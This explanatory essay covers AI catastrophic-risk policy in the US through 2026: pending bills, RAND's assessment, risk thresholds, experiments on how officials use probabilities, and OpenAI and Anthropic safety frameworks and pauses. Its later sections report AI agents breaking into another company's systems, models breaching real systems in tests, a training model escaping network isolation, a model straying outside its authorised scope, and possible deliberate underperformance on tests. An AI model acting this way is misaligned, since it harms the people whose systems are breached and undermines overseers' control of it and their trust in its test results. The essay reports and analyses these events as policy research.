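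A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar does not rely on an estimate of how likely catastrophe is. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause some advanced AI development until a new federal body existed to oversee it. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, reports that the ban would include any system powerful enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity or end human control. Crowell & Moring lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured computer systems and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Regulators could test for these abilities without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. They would still have to decide how much ability is too much, because AI already speeds up the work of the companies that build it.

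Another proposal, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown once an AI system had caused certain catastrophic incidents. The secretary would not need a forecast to act, but for the largest harms the order would come too late.

Congress has not passed any of these bills. Those still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

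### When Congress asked for the numbers

Congress had already asked for the kind of catastrophe estimates that AI legislation leaves out. Few laws have requested them as directly as the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence law. The Act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years, and to estimate separately how likely each major threat was and how much harm it would do, wherever credible estimates were feasible.

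The Department of Homeland Security gave the job to RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published by Henry Willis and colleagues in October 2024, covered asteroids and comets, very large volcanic eruptions, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. The evidence was best for asteroids and volcanoes, because craters and rock layers record how often impacts and eruptions have happened. Willis and colleagues expected the risk from the other four to grow over the next decade. The report described how AI might worsen other dangers, disrupt institutions and weaken human control, but gave no probability that a regulator could compare with a limit.

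RAND's answer was therefore least precise about the threat that legislators have since tried hardest to regulate. The request could still have been useful, because an official judgement that the risk from AI is growing can help put it on the agenda, and the report recommended research to reduce the uncertainty. But there is little sign that the report shaped the laws that followed. California enacted SB 53 eleven months later, and the law's findings do not mention the report and could have been written without it.

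### Numerical limits or precaution

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, makes the case for numerical limits on risk itself, which it calls risk thresholds. One such limit might be that an AI system must not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper argues that a risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm that people want to avoid. A list of dangerous abilities does not explain why a particular level of ability is too high.

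They also accept that risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to work out capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on capabilities, which are easier to test. They think regulators should eventually set the limits, since the public bears much of the risk.

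The epidemic study can show how this would work. Suppose a government decided that AI may add no more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills over 100,000 people. On the experts' median estimates, an AI system that matches the virologists' test score adds 1.2 points, which exceeds the limit, but only 0.1 points with the safeguards in the study. To apply the limit, officials could then require those safeguards for any model that reached that score, without estimating the risk again for every release.

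The example also shows two weaknesses. The safeguards include compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which a government can impose but an AI developer can't. And if the experts' figure of 1.5% were ten times too high, the rule would burden companies for little benefit. A numerical limit gives people a reason to argue over the estimate, as Fouchier and his critics did over altered flu viruses. A law would have to specify whose estimate counts and how others can check it. While the estimates remain poor, an AI regulator could treat the limit as a guide, as nuclear regulators do with their safety goals.

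Advocates of precaution think the law should not wait for better estimates. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, the best-known statement of their view, states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. For AI, advocates argue that a reliable probability of extinction is unavailable because there are no past human extinctions to count, so a rule that required one would in practice permit everything. A government could instead make developers show that a system is safe before they build or release it, as the Sanders–Casar bill would for advanced models. The 1977 ozone law and the warning against mirror bacteria are precedents for acting without a numerical probability.

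Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. A halt to AI development, for instance, could delay medical treatments or leave the lead to a less careful country. He still supports a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under this principle, a government gives special weight to avoiding the worst outcome but also considers the drawbacks of doing so.

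The burden a law imposes probably explains much of how AI laws have turned out. Requiring a company to publish its safety plans is a small enough burden to justify at almost any probability of catastrophe, so legislators could pass SB 53 without agreeing on a probability. The Rio Declaration's reference to cost-effective measures also supports disclosure requirements more easily than a permanent ban. Supporters of the ban have to show that the danger is likely enough to outweigh what people would give up, or persuade others that some risks are unacceptable even when nobody can estimate them.

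## How politicians respond to numbers about AI extinction

Many legislators have heard estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, though legislators have passed AI laws that don't include one. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. That week dozens of members of Congress called for action, but by December Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk from AI. Experiments with officials and the response to a forecast of Covid-19 deaths give some idea of how much such numbers can influence politicians.

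### Numbers compared with words

Many national security officials avoid numerical probabilities. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Defenders of such rules fear that a number makes a guess look like a measurement, and that decision-makers will then be too ready to act on it.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 officials at two American military colleges, most of them officers around the rank of colonel, and on 3,017 people recruited online. In the first experiment, participants read invented scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some saw the chances in words, such as "likely", and others saw a matching percentage, such as 65%. They then rated their support for the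 action and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

There is little sign that numbers encourage rash action. At one college, 199 officials read only about the hostage rescue. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while their support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. At the other college, 208 officials read all three scenarios, and their average support differed by only 0.10 between words and numbers, which could easily be chance. Online participants were clearly more cautious with numbers, but the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes mainly from the hostage scenario.

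Caution is harder to define for AI than for a hostage rescue. An official who becomes more cautious about a raid to free hostages decides against it. A senator who becomes more cautious after hearing a probability of extinction might want developers to slow down, or might refuse to impose an expensive halt over an uncertain danger. The scenarios also used probabilities such as 35%, 50% and 80%, whereas forecasters often disagree about whether the chance of extinction is closer to 0.4% or 3%.

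In a second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves, for example the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Friedman and colleagues scored each answer by the squared difference between the probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so a lower score is better. Suppose an official is right 80% of the time. If she always says 80%, her average score is

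0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

If she always says 95%, it is

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² ≈ 0.18

or about 14% worse. The officials who answered in numbers scored 14% worse than those who answered in words, and for the same reason, since they chose probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. Among the better half of the participants, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. The problem may also be fairly easy to correct. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

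### How far officials change their minds

When people learn something new, they usually move part of the way from their old belief towards the evidence:

new belief = old belief + *k* × (evidence − old belief)

*k* ranges from 0, for someone who ignores the evidence, to 1, for someone who adopts it completely. If an official with a *k* of 0.5 expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points and then reads a study that found 5, she will now expect 4.

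Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured *k* for people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and workshops the two banks ran. About a fifth of the 400 respondents were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff or researchers. Respondents predicted how cash payments or school meals would affect enrolment, saw randomly varied results, and predicted again. On one measure, *k* was 0.17 higher when the results were better than the respondent had expected. When Vivalt and Coville left out answers with a *k* below 0 or above 1, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

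Respondents also seemed to pay too little attention to how uncertain the results were, though the evidence for this was weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies a typical respondent would expect an effect about 9% larger than the evidence justified, and would consider a range of effects plausible that was 31% too narrow. Policymakers did not clearly differ from researchers in either bias, but they started out more confident while knowing less about the programmes.

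Uncertainty did affect how respondents spent money. They divided a small fund of real money among cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw larger effects put 7.1 percentage points more of the fund into cash payments. Those who saw more uncertain results put 8.4 points less into cash payments and 5.7 points more into research. Politicians who hear widely differing probabilities of extinction may similarly prefer to pay for research.

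If people also give more weight to good news than to bad news about dangers, politicians will tend to underreact to a high probability of extinction. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) found little sign of this bias among Brazilian officials. In their first experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the results of a study on early childhood programmes. Their beliefs moved towards the results on average, and moved further when the study was large, but about a quarter of the officials did not change their minds. Fears of a disaster may work differently from hopes for a childhood programme.

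The second experiment followed what mayors actually did. Hjort and colleagues took 1,818 mayors who were attending a convention and invited about half of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session. A presenter described research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors had received no invitation were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors went, so the invitation itself raised adoption by about

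0.38 × 10 ≈ 4 percentage points

This is better evidence of influence than any historical case because mayors were invited at random. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may have responded to the reminder that such letters existed rather than to the research. The letters were also cheap, and mayors have wide power over local policy. An extinction estimate, by contrast, describes a danger without recommending a remedy, and no member of Congress can pass a law alone.

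### The Covid-19 forecast of March 2020

In March 2020 a forecast of Covid-19 deaths appeared to change two governments' policies within days. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published by Imperial College London on 16 March, projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals did anything to slow the disease.

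This was a consequence model, and its main assumptions were easy to see. A review by the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford, CEBM's *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020), lists an early infection rate of 2.4 new cases for each existing one, with 81% of the population eventually infected. Great Britain had about 65 million people, which gives

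65 million × 0.81 ≈ 53 million infections

so 510,000 deaths means that roughly 1% of infected people would die. A critic who thought the disease less deadly could change that one percentage and recalculate the total.

The modellers also estimated that isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping older people apart from others could halve the number of deaths, according to Imperial College London's announcement, *COVID-19*. That would still leave about 255,000 deaths in Great Britain, which was an argument for stricter measures.

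Journalists immediately credited the report with a change of policy. Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course* (2020) claimed that its warnings had led both governments to correct their strategies. The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported that Boris Johnson's government had used the forecasts to design tougher measures. It also reported that Deborah Birx, the White House task force coordinator, had cited the report's finding that a whole household should quarantine for 14 days if one member fell ill. Birx's remark is more specific evidence because it connects the model to a particular measure.

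The report may not have caused the change. *Report 9* states that its modelling had already informed policy in Britain and other countries "in recent weeks". Officials therefore knew some of the results before publication, so the short gap between the report and the new measures is weak evidence of when they changed their minds. They also had other reasons for alarm. Italy had locked down a week earlier as its hospitals filled, and President Trump had declared a national emergency three days before the report appeared.

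Both governments might have imposed strict measures soon afterwards without the model, but the report could still have led them to act sooner. If infections double every five days, a government that acts ten days earlier faces a quarter as many infections. The forecast also had advantages that estimates of AI extinction lack. The epidemic had already begun, so nobody had to estimate whether it would happen. Officials could use hospital admissions over the next few weeks to check whether the model was roughly right, and they could choose from a list of measures whose effects the modellers had estimated.

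### The 2023 statement and the British summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Roll Call's *Experts say AI poses 'extinction' level of risk*, more than 350 people signed it, including the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

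On 18 May, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's majority leader, gave a speech calling for Congress to move fast on AI. Roll Call quoted it to suggest that he had heard the statement's message, but the statement appeared twelve days after the speech and cannot have prompted it. Altman's request to senators for regulation, two days before the speech, may have influenced Schumer, as may the meetings that he and his staff had held with more than 100 executives, scientists and other experts.

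The statement is a more plausible influence on the British summit, which Rishi Sunak announced eight days after the statement appeared. But Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May, so he may have had the idea before he saw it. The governments that attended in November signed a declaration warning of possible catastrophic harm, but it did not include an estimate of how likely that harm was.

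In the United States, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, and Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. In 2024, a bipartisan group that Schumer had formed recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Congress held discussions and collected advice but made no major effort to require safeguards.

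### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had worked there for four months and gave up his shares by leaving. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who studies how to make AI systems follow human values, replied that Coxon was right. The Indian Express quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

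Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but some Republicans, called for urgent action that week. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington needed to "wake up". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, pointed to the bill on catastrophic risks that he was negotiating with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

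The members who wanted action disagreed about what to do. Ted Lieu promoted his bill for an emergency shutdown switch, while Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar prepared theirs to ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan special committee. Such a committee would gather information before Congress acted, and some officials in Friedman and colleagues' experiment favoured that approach when they saw numbers. But Congress often sets up committees when its members cannot agree on a law, so Gallego's proposal is weak evidence that Hubinger's estimate had the same effect.

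Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, and that he worried instead about what would happen if the United States lost its lead over China. Someone with that view would see slowing down as the dangerous choice, and an estimated 10% chance of extinction would matter to him only if he believed the estimate.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the warnings as fear of data centres and of change, dressed up in well-written tweets, according to a Bloomberg account cited in The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). The article adds that the Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic after labelling the company a risk to its supply chain. The dispute gave Michael a reason to doubt the company's researchers that was unrelated to their estimates.

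Some Democrats were also unconvinced. Speaking anonymously to Solender, the senior Democrat on one House committee disagreed with Coxon and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. A higher number may therefore persuade some politicians less than a lower one would. The lawmaker still supported a special committee, partly because its staff could do the work of learning about AI.

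### How the 10% figure changed as people repeated it

Hubinger gave his own estimate, which covered ten years. Coxon described what other people believed, gave no probability and wrote of the end of the decade, a little over four years away. News reports soon mixed the two statements. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes the estimate to several Anthropic researchers and gives the period as "this decade", although the article itself reports Hubinger's version correctly. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction in the next decade, which is a much weaker claim because even a one-in-a-billion chance is not zero.

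| Version | Whose belief | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | "The people building AI" | None | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger's post | His own | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Los Angeles Times, headline | Nobody named | 10% | None |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | Anthropic researchers | More than 10% | This decade |
| Scribner | AI researchers | Above zero | The next decade |
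| The Korea Daily, on Coxon's post | AI developers | None | Within a decade |

The Korea Daily changed the warning in the other direction, giving Coxon's developers a decade instead of four years. It also described the Anthropic employees who agreed with him as executives, which would make the warning sound more like company policy than the opinion of a few researchers.

The change from "the next decade" to "this decade" affects the size of the risk considerably. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years means a yearly risk of

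1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.0%

whereas a 10% chance by the end of 2030, about 4.3 years after the posts, means

1 − 0.9^(1/4.3) ≈ 2.4%

At the higher rate, the chance of extinction over ten years would be about 22%. If the danger grew over time, as many who worry about AI expect, the two versions would differ even more, because less of Hubinger's 10% would apply to the years before 2031.

A politician who read only a headline or summary could easily have attributed to Hubinger a number he never gave. This may not have affected anyone's decision. None of the lawmakers whom Solender and The Indian Express quote repeated the 10%, though others may have done so elsewhere. The quoted lawmakers responded to the claim that people who build AI think it might kill everyone, which would have been alarming for any of the time periods in the table.

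### Why these warnings had more effect

Estimates of about a one-in-ten chance of disaster had been available to politicians for years before September. Scribner lists about 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Amodei, Hubinger's chief executive. Hinton gave 10–20% on CNN in August 2026, but called such estimates wild guesses that reflect a gut feeling. The median answer in surveys of AI researchers was already 5% or 10%. These numbers refer to different events and periods.

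The order of events also suggests that the number was not essential. Solender credits Coxon's post, which contained no probability, with starting the alarm in Congress. Hubinger's reply may have made the warning more quotable and harder to dismiss as one man's opinion, but politicians might well have reacted much the same if he had agreed with Coxon without giving a number.

Coxon's resignation was new, and it had cost him something. Suppose a senator thinks that a researcher who warns of extinction is as likely to be seeking attention as to be sincere. If one in ten sincere researchers would give up a job and shares over the issue, but only one in a hundred attention-seekers would, then on hearing of the resignation the senator should raise the chance that he is sincere from 50% to

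0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

A sincere person can still be wrong, so the senator should revise the probability of extinction by much less. The resignation also counters a common suspicion, which the Los Angeles Times attributes to "some cynics", that AI companies talk about danger to attract rules that would keep out new competitors. Coxon no longer stood to gain from such rules as an employee or shareholder, but Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

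That summer's incidents had made the warnings easier to believe. In July about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had helped break into another company's systems. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI a formal inquiry about the attack, responding to an event rather than a forecast. Such an incident gives politicians an example of AI agents doing harm that their developer did not intend, though it does not show that AI could kill everyone.

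Some of the policies that newspapers reported alongside the warnings were already under way before them. Thune told Reuters in July that his bill would address catastrophic risks, and six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits the same month. In August, Sanders asked AI companies to pause development. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on checking AI systems the day after Coxon's post, but legislators had already passed both. Coxon and Hubinger could still have given these efforts more urgency.

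The calls for a special session and the sudden interest of dozens of members are harder to explain without the warnings, since both came within days of the warnings and referred to them directly. But the resignation, Hubinger's estimate and the memory of the July attack all reached politicians at about the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. An experiment like the one on Brazilian mayors could isolate the effect of the number by showing some officials a warning that includes it and others the same warning without it.

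### The election and the new Congress

Congress had little time to act because the House planned to meet for only four more days before the election. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, scheduled a vote on data centres but showed no sign of planning a broader AI bill. Many Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027.

On 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Voters could have given that answer because they feared losing a job to AI, objected to a nearby data centre, or feared extinction. Democrats have good reason to think voters want action on AI, but the poll does not show that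 estimates of extinction risk won them any seats.

The clearest change in Congress by 1 December was the formation of a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Its more than two dozen members plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Incoming committee leaders had opposed the proposal for a special committee because they wanted to keep their own authority over AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was revising the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican partner on the bill. Cruz, who had pointed to his bill in September, now hoped that the parties would agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

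Schumer's spokeswoman promised comprehensive legislation on the dangers AI poses to national security, workers and consumers, but did not mention extinction. A broad bill may attract more votes, because members can support audits or protection for workers whether they put the chance of extinction at 10% or at zero. Breadth also makes it harder to tell later whether an extinction estimate contributed to the law.

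Lawmakers moved faster on chip exports that autumn. After a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and sales of its chips to China, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding stricter export limits to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers already had several draft bills on chip exports that they could attach to this larger bill.

Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, and he can veto any bill the new Congress passes. Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto, assuming every Democrat voted to override.

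## What AI companies act on when they hold back

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their AI development without waiting for a law to require it. OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, and shelved a model it had planned to release. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier work and later put off training its next flagship model. Both companies had already published frameworks for deciding when to add safeguards or stop, but neither framework sets a probability of catastrophe at which the company would act.

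### From threat scenario to safeguard

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. In most of them, staff start with a threat scenario, such as a person with basic scientific training using AI to make a known biological weapon. They then work out what a model would have to be able to do to make the scenario realistic, and that ability becomes the capability threshold. If tests suggest that a new model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards, restricts access or stops work.

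OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. To be included, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" means that staff can identify a chain of causes leading to the harm, with no minimum probability required.

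OpenAI has two thresholds in each area. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, and the company must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, and the company must have safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

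Preset scores on automated tests suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then considers all the evidence and judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Senior management can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, arguing that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still lists capability thresholds. For each one, it gives the company's own plans and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not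 promise to follow those recommendations alone.

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must analyse the danger that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision. GovAI concluded that, on balance, it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow.

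### What counts as severe

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic gives no figure, but uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Both definitions set a much higher bar than the state laws, whose threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. A single cyberattack that did $20 billion of property damage could be a catastrophe under California law without being severe by OpenAI's definition. Each company covers its legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose in May 2026.

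OpenAI's numerical threshold for severe harm has affected at least one decision about which dangers the company tracks most closely. In 2025 the company stopped treating persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate voters, as one of the dangers in its framework, because persuasion did not fit the criteria for severe harm.

The frameworks also contain numbers for capability. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI to double the rate of AI progress. This threshold does not estimate the chance that faster progress ends in disaster.

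### Converting thresholds into expected harm

Companies word their thresholds so differently that outsiders can hardly compare them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing thresholds as ad hoc, with little justification, and tries to make them comparable by converting them into expected harm. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns the additional expected harm from its use. Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold.

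Two models released in April 2026 show the practical difference a formal threshold makes. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High, introduced safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on a hacking test, but its release did not trigger any step in Anthropic's policy. A company can still restrict a model without a formal threshold, but outsiders then have no rule to hold it to.

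Anterola and colleagues use a version of Murray and colleagues' formula to work out the marginal risk from each type of attack. They add up the results and multiply the total by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's service, and lower if only vetted customers can. It can be higher than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

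As a baseline they take an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year if the public could use it. To keep the addition below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce exposure to

1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 1.5%

of the level under public access. A programme for vetted customers would thus have to prevent about 98.5% of the additional harm. To check whether a real programme does so, an auditor would need to know how often criminals pass the vetting, take over a customer's account or trick the model into helping them.

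Anterola and colleagues call the figures illustrative. The exposure factors are their own judgements, and the total leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders. About 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, against which defenders also use AI. Even if defenders cancelled out all of that harm, $18.25 billion a year would remain, so the conclusion that harm from public access exceeds $1 billion is fairly robust within the model. But the law's $1 billion figure is for a single incident, and the model adds up a whole year of mostly small ones, so a total above $1 billion does not mean that a catastrophe in the legal sense is likely.

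Anterola and colleagues finally propose a threshold that hardly depends on this calculation, and they say it would stand even if the harm figures changed. They would require extra safeguards for any model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models had always failed.

Their rule is also more sensitive to luck than they intend. To stop one fortunate attempt from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough to put it above zero. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would therefore trigger the rule in ten attempts with a probability of

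1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

For AI research, they derive a threshold from the companies' own wording instead of from expected harm, because there is no history of automated research to model. OpenAI's Critical level includes progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several" means three, that is 15 months of progress in three, or 12 more than the trend. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which over a year would produce 24 months of progress in 12, also 12 more than the trend.

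### Why the biological evidence is too thin

Anterola and colleagues could not set a limit for biological weapons. For cybercrime, they could compare the number of attacks, the success rate and the damage with records of real incidents. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so their success rate has never been observed and the damage they would do is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these numbers, as they did in the study of AI-enabled epidemics, but there are no outcomes to check the estimates against.

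The tests cover only some stages of an attack. The researchers divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each to get the overall chance. AI helps most with finding information, which is already the easiest part. If attackers would succeed at planning 80% of the time without AI, perfect advice could raise their overall chance by at most a quarter. Help with a practical stage that normally succeeds 1% of the time could raise the overall chance up to a hundredfold. Models have reached the top of the range on some written tests, but no standard test exists for the hardest practical stages.

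Anthropic has come closest with trials in which experts plan a whole project with or without AI. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. Reviewers then judged the newer Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. A model that recognises a test may also perform worse on purpose.

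Anterola and colleagues propose that a future limit should measure how much AI helps with the practical stages, but they do not say whether any current model exceeds it. They also warn that laboratory automation is making these stages easier, so their present difficulty is not a permanent safeguard.

### The restraint of 2026

OpenAI first held back in July, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) states that "immediately following" the incident, the company stopped using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once that work was secure enough. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitored the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which models used tools.

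On 7 August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in a coming model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company based this on preliminary tests. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Because Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, these measures are the clearest example from that summer of a company acting on a capability threshold.

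On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited both the attack and the evidence about Astra, and said that rapid progress in its research had made the work more urgent. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said the changes were not only a response to the attack.

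These pauses only partly followed the written framework. The 2025 text calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August it was still planning the rewrite. The threshold led to only a partial pause, with some training and testing of Astra continuing under the new security rules. OpenAI had not yet formally rated Astra as Critical, so it did not clearly break its framework.

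OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating at the start of September and released GPT-6 Astra that month with limits on its cyber features. It also rated a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers received it on 5 November, with more to follow. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The Critical threshold determined who could use a model, much as the exposure factor does in Anterola and colleagues' calculation.

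On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI gave a vaguer reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If that report is correct, OpenAI stopped the release because of a test result, before any outside harm occurred.

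Anthropic acted after incidents of its own. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its November delay to its next flagship model is harder to classify, because Dario Amodei's argument for a binding law is about the pace of the whole industry rather than a finding about one model.

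| Company and date in 2026 | What it held back | Reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs with code execution or internet tools | Hugging Face attack | Incident |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | Could not rule out Critical ability | Test result and threshold |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | The attack and the evidence about Astra | Incident and threshold |
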